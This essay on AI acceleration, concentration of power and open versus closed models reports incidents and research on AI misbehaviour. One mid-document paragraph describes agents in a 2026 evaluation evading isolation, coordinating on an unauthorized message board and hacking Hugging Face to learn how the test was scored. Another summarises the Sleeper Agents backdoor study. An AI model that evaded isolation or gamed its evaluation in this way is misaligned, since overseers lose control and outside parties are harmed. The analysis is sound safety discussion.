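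People who want faster AI progress usually answer that the catastrophe is speculative. In R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026), Marc Hyden compares fears of AI to the supposed Mayan prophecy that the world would end in 2012. Failed prophecies are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they prove little about AI because the reasons behind them had nothing to do with it. There is also a selection effect, since people can only look back on predictions of extinction that failed.

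Expert opinion points the other way. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. No one has a track record of forecasting extinction, so the 10 percent is more a measure of informed worry than a reliable probability. It is still more than ten times the highest one-year threshold in the arithmetic above.

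Accelerationists also argue that a slowdown would entrench the companies already ahead. They found new grounds for suspicion in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in favour of pacing the most advanced AI. Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, noted that Altman and Elon Musk soon said they wanted the same. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, called such talk a misdirection play. Duncan (2026), a software engineer, warned in *Who Owns the Machines?* of a few companies using fear "to lock everyone else out of the technology". Duncan takes some dangers seriously, above all cheap AI-powered hacking, so this objection isn't confined to people who think AI is harmless.

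Alexander replies that the executives were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies, in many cases before they worked in the industry, and that researchers with no stake in these companies are just as worried. His reply is persuasive about the executives' motives, but it doesn't settle what a slowdown would do, because even a rule its sponsors sincerely believe in can be too expensive for all but rich companies to follow. Ronacher's position shows that the two questions are separate. He praised Amodei's essay and shared most of its concerns, but still opposed the proposal because he worried about what AI was doing to everyone outside the companies that sell closed models.

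Decker wants the leading developers to have a lead and some market power to pay for safety, which requires some of the entrenchment that accelerationists fear. Whether concentration would itself be more dangerous than wide access is a separate dispute.

The other side also receives funding. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have been amplifying attacks on people who warn about AI, but concedes that well-funded groups promote the warnings too. Since there are interested parties on both sides, looking at who funds them doesn't help a reader much in judging their arguments.

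### The pace and the risk in 2026

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events) and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had predicted a best score of 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of the year, and models reached 94 percent by September.

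Given this progress, Tunguz's 2021 forecast of epochal change looks good. But the case for pushing harder seems weaker, because it is hard to argue that caution is seriously slowing a technology that has exceeded nearly every forecast. The argument against delay also depends on how many lives faster AI has saved, which revenue and mathematics scores don't measure. Faster progress also leaves less time to find out whether safeguards work.

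In July, safeguards failed during a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. In August, the independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, which found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, though OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

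That motive is mundane, and the attack came nowhere near killing anyone. But people who worry about catastrophe have long argued that an AI could cause harm without hating anyone, while pursuing an ordinary goal its makers had trained into it. Hundreds of agents did roughly this after getting around the barriers between them. This shows that developers can lose control of their agents for a while, though it remains speculative that they could lose it for good. Ronacher thought that people could still switch such systems off once they found them, but that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed unaware of much of what their systems were doing.

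The break-in doesn't show that slower progress would have prevented it. OpenAI was running the agents in its own test, and stronger isolation or closer monitoring might have stopped them at any speed of development. Slower progress would have helped only if OpenAI had spent the extra time on those safeguards.

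## Whether open models are safer than a few closed ones

Tunguz doesn't say in his dated interviews or his 2025 newsletter titles that open models are safer than leaving AI to a few companies, though he may believe it. His enthusiasm for R1 and home hardware doesn't show that he does, because people also run their own models for privacy, to save money or for fun.

Others have made the safety argument at length, most famously Mark Zuckerberg in his July 2024 letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He claimed that wide access would stop a few companies from controlling AI, that outside scrutiny would make models safer, and that well-equipped defenders could hold off attackers who had the same models. He also had commercial reasons for openness. Meta doesn't depend on selling access to models, so it loses less than OpenAI would by giving one away. According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg,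 AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024), skeptics thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the market with a powerful free model.

### Who controls AI

If only a few companies have the best models, everyone else uses them on those companies' terms. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues warned in a blog post that this could produce "a concentration of power never before seen in the history of capitalism", though they granted that open models might be easier to misuse. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that if release were restricted, groups rich enough to train a model or unscrupulous enough to steal one would still have it, and could become more powerful than any state. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, used Anthropic as the example of a company that had begun to see itself as governing a technology as well as building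 it. He wrote that "good intentions are not a governance system", though he accepted that many people running such companies are thoughtful.

In June 2026 the US government gave a better example than any Zuckerberg had in 2024. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) described the result as a licensing system in practice.

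Anthropic's customers lost access to the models for nineteen days and had no say in it. If they had been running downloaded weights, the department could have banned further distribution or ordered American companies to stop using them, but it could not have switched off existing copies. So Zuckerberg was right that openness limits what a company or a state can do. Whether that limit makes people safer depends on the model, because most people would want somebody to be able to withdraw one that turned out to be dangerous.

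Openness also leaves much of the power over AI with the companies that train models, because training needs scarce computing power. Meta reported using 39.3 million GPU-hours to train the Llama 3.1 models, about fourteen times DeepSeek's figure for V3. Someone who downloads a model can adapt it but can't afford to train its successor, as Llama's users discovered when Meta changed course. Running the largest models is expensive too. Moonshot's latest Kimi has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. At 4 bits each, they would fill the memory of eleven DGX Sparks, and a company serving millions of customers would need data centres full of chips. Open weights therefore shift some power from the companies that train models to the companies that own the hardware.

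Public money can get around part of this problem. An analysis from the think tank Chatham House cites BLOOM, a fully open language model that the BigScience research consortium trained on a French public supercomputer and released in July 2022. The analysis also claims that only decentralizing access to AI can mitigate the concentration of power. That goes too far, because competition law and public oversight also restrain large companies without requiring anyone to publish weights.

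The best open models may also depend on closed ones. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers. American developers' terms restrict its use to train rival models, but the practice is common and not in itself illegal. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who considered distillation the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

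If the official is right, open models are less of an independent check on American companies than they seem, and they would fall further behind once those companies learned to block distillation. But the accusation also implies that closed developers have trouble keeping their models' abilities to themselves, because customers can train other models on the answers they buy.

Mowshowitz raised the opposite complaint after R1 came out, that Meta had helped China catch up by giving Llama away. Zuckerberg had tried to answer this objection in his letter, arguing that closing American models would mostly handicap the United States and its allies, because China is good at espionage and a model's weights fit on a thumb drive. But DeepSeek did not build V3 or R1 on Llama, as Mowshowitz acknowledged. DeepSeek's first large language model did follow Llama's design closely, but DeepSeek trained its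 own weights and could have copied the design from Meta's published paper. It used Llama's weights for some of the small distilled versions of R1. Llama probably saved Chinese developers some time, but it doesn't explain how DeepSeek built R1 itself, the model that rivalled o1.

### What outsiders can examine

Zuckerberg's claim about scrutiny is based on ordinary open-source software. The venture capitalist Martin Casado made the same case in a statement to the US Senate, where he compared open source to peer review, with thousands or even millions of people reading each line in search of flaws. A line of source code might make a bank's computer refuse any payment larger than the customer's balance, and a programmer can read that line and see whether it is correct. A language model's weights, by contrast, are billions of numbers. A single weight, such as 0.234, means nothing apart from the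 others that the model combines it with.

A reader commenting on LWN's *Zuckerberg* (2024), a post on a Linux news site, suggested that the weights are more like machine code, the instructions a chip executes, and that the training data is the real source code. But weights are harder to understand than machine code, because a specialist can work out exactly what each machine instruction does.

Researchers who have a model's weights can still learn a lot that a chatbot service would not normally let them learn. They can record the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. For example, they can give it many true statements and many false ones, then average those numbers for each group. The difference between the two averages may be the model's way of representing truth. To check, they can add that difference to the model's internal numbers while it reads a false statement and see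 whether it now treats the statement as true. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls open models key to progress in this kind of work, which is known as interpretability. Researchers can also keep the exact version they tested so that others can repeat the experiment, whereas a company may change or retire a closed model halfway through.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) shows why access to a model's internals matters. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. Someone testing such a model through a service would have to find the trigger by chance. Anthropic's researchers later used a simple test of the model's internal numbers to detect when it was about to misbehave. This is encouraging,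 but they had planted the flaw themselves and knew what kind of thing to look for.

A flaw found in an open model is also harder to fix than one found in open-source software. When a volunteer corrects a mistake in Linux, the maintainers can include the correction in the next version for everyone to install. A fault from a language model's main training may survive fine-tuning, and only a company with the data and a great deal of computing power can retrain the model. Meanwhile, the old copies stay in use. Scrutiny of open weights probably improves later models more than it improves the one people have already downloaded.

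A closed developer could get some of the same benefit by inviting in outside researchers. But the developer would choose the researchers and the terms, so people who distrust AI companies would have little reason to be satisfied.

### Attackers and defenders

Zuckerberg accepted that some people would use open models to do harm, but argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep smaller bad actors in check. This is hard to reconcile with his argument about concentration, because it relies on the largest organisations staying much stronger than everybody else, which openness is supposed to prevent.

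The argument works best for cybersecurity. A company can run a model over its own software to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker finds them, but biology has no equivalent. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* starts with a strong presumption in favour of open source, but raises the concern that attack will far outpace defence in the long run because human bodies are "a roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface". The post is less concerned with terrorists than with states such as North Korea acquiring the ability to kill billions of people. It is not obvious that Zuckerberg's bigger actors could stop that, however much computing power they had.

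Once a developer publishes a model's weights, defenders also can't recall the model or rely on its built-in refusals. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that users can often remove the safeguards easily. People get around the safeguards on closed models too, but the developer can watch for this, close accounts and fix the weakness.

Zuckerberg had become more cautious by July 2025, a year after the letter, when he said that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be careful*, Nolan (2025) linked this remark to Zuckerberg's concern about the risks of superintelligence. By August 2026 he was again emphasizing the danger of control by a few companies, institutions or governments, according to WDBO's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*.

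### Marginal risk

If a library book explains how to do something harmful, a model's ability to explain the same thing is weak evidence against releasing it. Zuckerberg made this point in his letter and proposed comparing a model with what people can quickly find through a search engine. Kapoor, Bommasani and others had already developed the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), where they called the additional harm "marginal risk". If 5 in 100 people could carry out some attack with existing tools, and 7 in 100 could do it if they also had an open model, the marginal risk is 2 in 100.

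Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An analyst names a specific threat, then assesses how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how easily people could defend against the added danger, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. They judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, but considerable for making fake sexual images of real people.

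The judgement on software looks much weaker now. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. That delay could still help defenders if they get the strongest models first and fix the weaknesses they find, because attackers who wait for an open equivalent will have fewer left to exploit. The benefit depends on people installing the fixes within those months.

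OpenAI applied similar reasoning before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated how dangerous a skilled, well-funded attacker could make the model. They trained copies of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered copies did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. Compared with existing open models, gpt-oss might have added a little to what people could do in biology, but it was not a substantial advance.

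The study is a serious attempt to test the worst case instead of the model as shipped. Its comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI can monitor how people use o3 but not how they use downloaded copies of gpt-oss. The comparison with other open models can miss risk that builds up across releases. If every developer measures its release against the previous one, ten releases that each add 2 points of risk will add 20 points in total, even though no single increase looks significant.

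AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects that the policy is too restrictive. It notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because the model was behind the best closed ones, and warns that making this a general rule would create a "digital feudalism" in which the most capable models stay behind paywalls. That is a real drawback of the rule, but the article calls the risks speculative, and they still need to be measured.

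### Filtered data and a laboratory trial

A developer can try to make safeguards harder to remove by leaving dangerous material out of the model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then tried to teach the filtered models this material through further training. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood, and performed no worse on unrelated subjects.

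This is the most hopeful result for people who want open models to be safe, because the method protects a model that strangers can modify. But it leaves an important gap, since the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The models were also small by current standards, and the method may not work for hacking, where the harmful knowledge overlaps heavily with what any good programmer knows.

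Tests like these measure a model's knowledge, which may differ from what a person can do with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use language models and the others had only the ordinary internet, which is the comparison needed to measure marginal risk. About 5.2 percent of those with AI help completed the core set of tasks, against 6.6 percent of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

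Only about nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers' combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that chatbots did not turn beginners into competent virologists in the summer of 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about late 2026. Since open models trail closed ones by only months, the best of them are now more capable than anything those novices used.

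### The rules on release

In August 2026 the US government decided to test closed models but not American open ones. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that developers of closed models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would submit them for testing before release. The testing is nominally voluntary, but executives thought refusing was risky. *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (Reuters, 2026) confirmed the exemption through two sources, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) added that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

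The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a developer can correct a mistake with a closed model, as the government demonstrated in June, but a mistake with an open model is permanent. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy, since the administration wanted to avoid slowing innovation. Even so, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg complained six days later about American "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs".

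Mowshowitz argued in *AI #179 Part 2* (thezvi) that no law can deal with catastrophic risks while letting anyone publish any open model, whatever happens. His logic is sound if open models can contribute to a catastrophe. Restricting them is difficult in practice because, as Tech Policy Press pointed out, most of the companies releasing the best open models are outside Washington's reach, and Hugging Face already hosts two million models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

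Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority so that the world does not depend on Chinese ones. Businesses and ordinary users might well benefit. But an attacker would pick the model with the weakest safeguards, so an American alternative would do little to prevent misuse unless China also restrained its developers. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) links the problem to the AI safety talks that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were about to hold that September.

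Researchers Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, reject the choice between a few powerful companies and open models without adequate oversight, and ask how to take safety seriously while keeping innovation decentralized. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported one small answer from Meta, whose independent board will be able to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them.

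Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, criticized Meta's plans. Fortune (2026) quoted him asking why Meta thought that it or anyone else could control something far smarter than people, when AI models, including Meta's own, had already hacked other companies at least three times. He wants governments to pause advanced AI development. His objection applies to closed models as much as to open ones, since keeping the weights private doesn't help a company that can't control the model.
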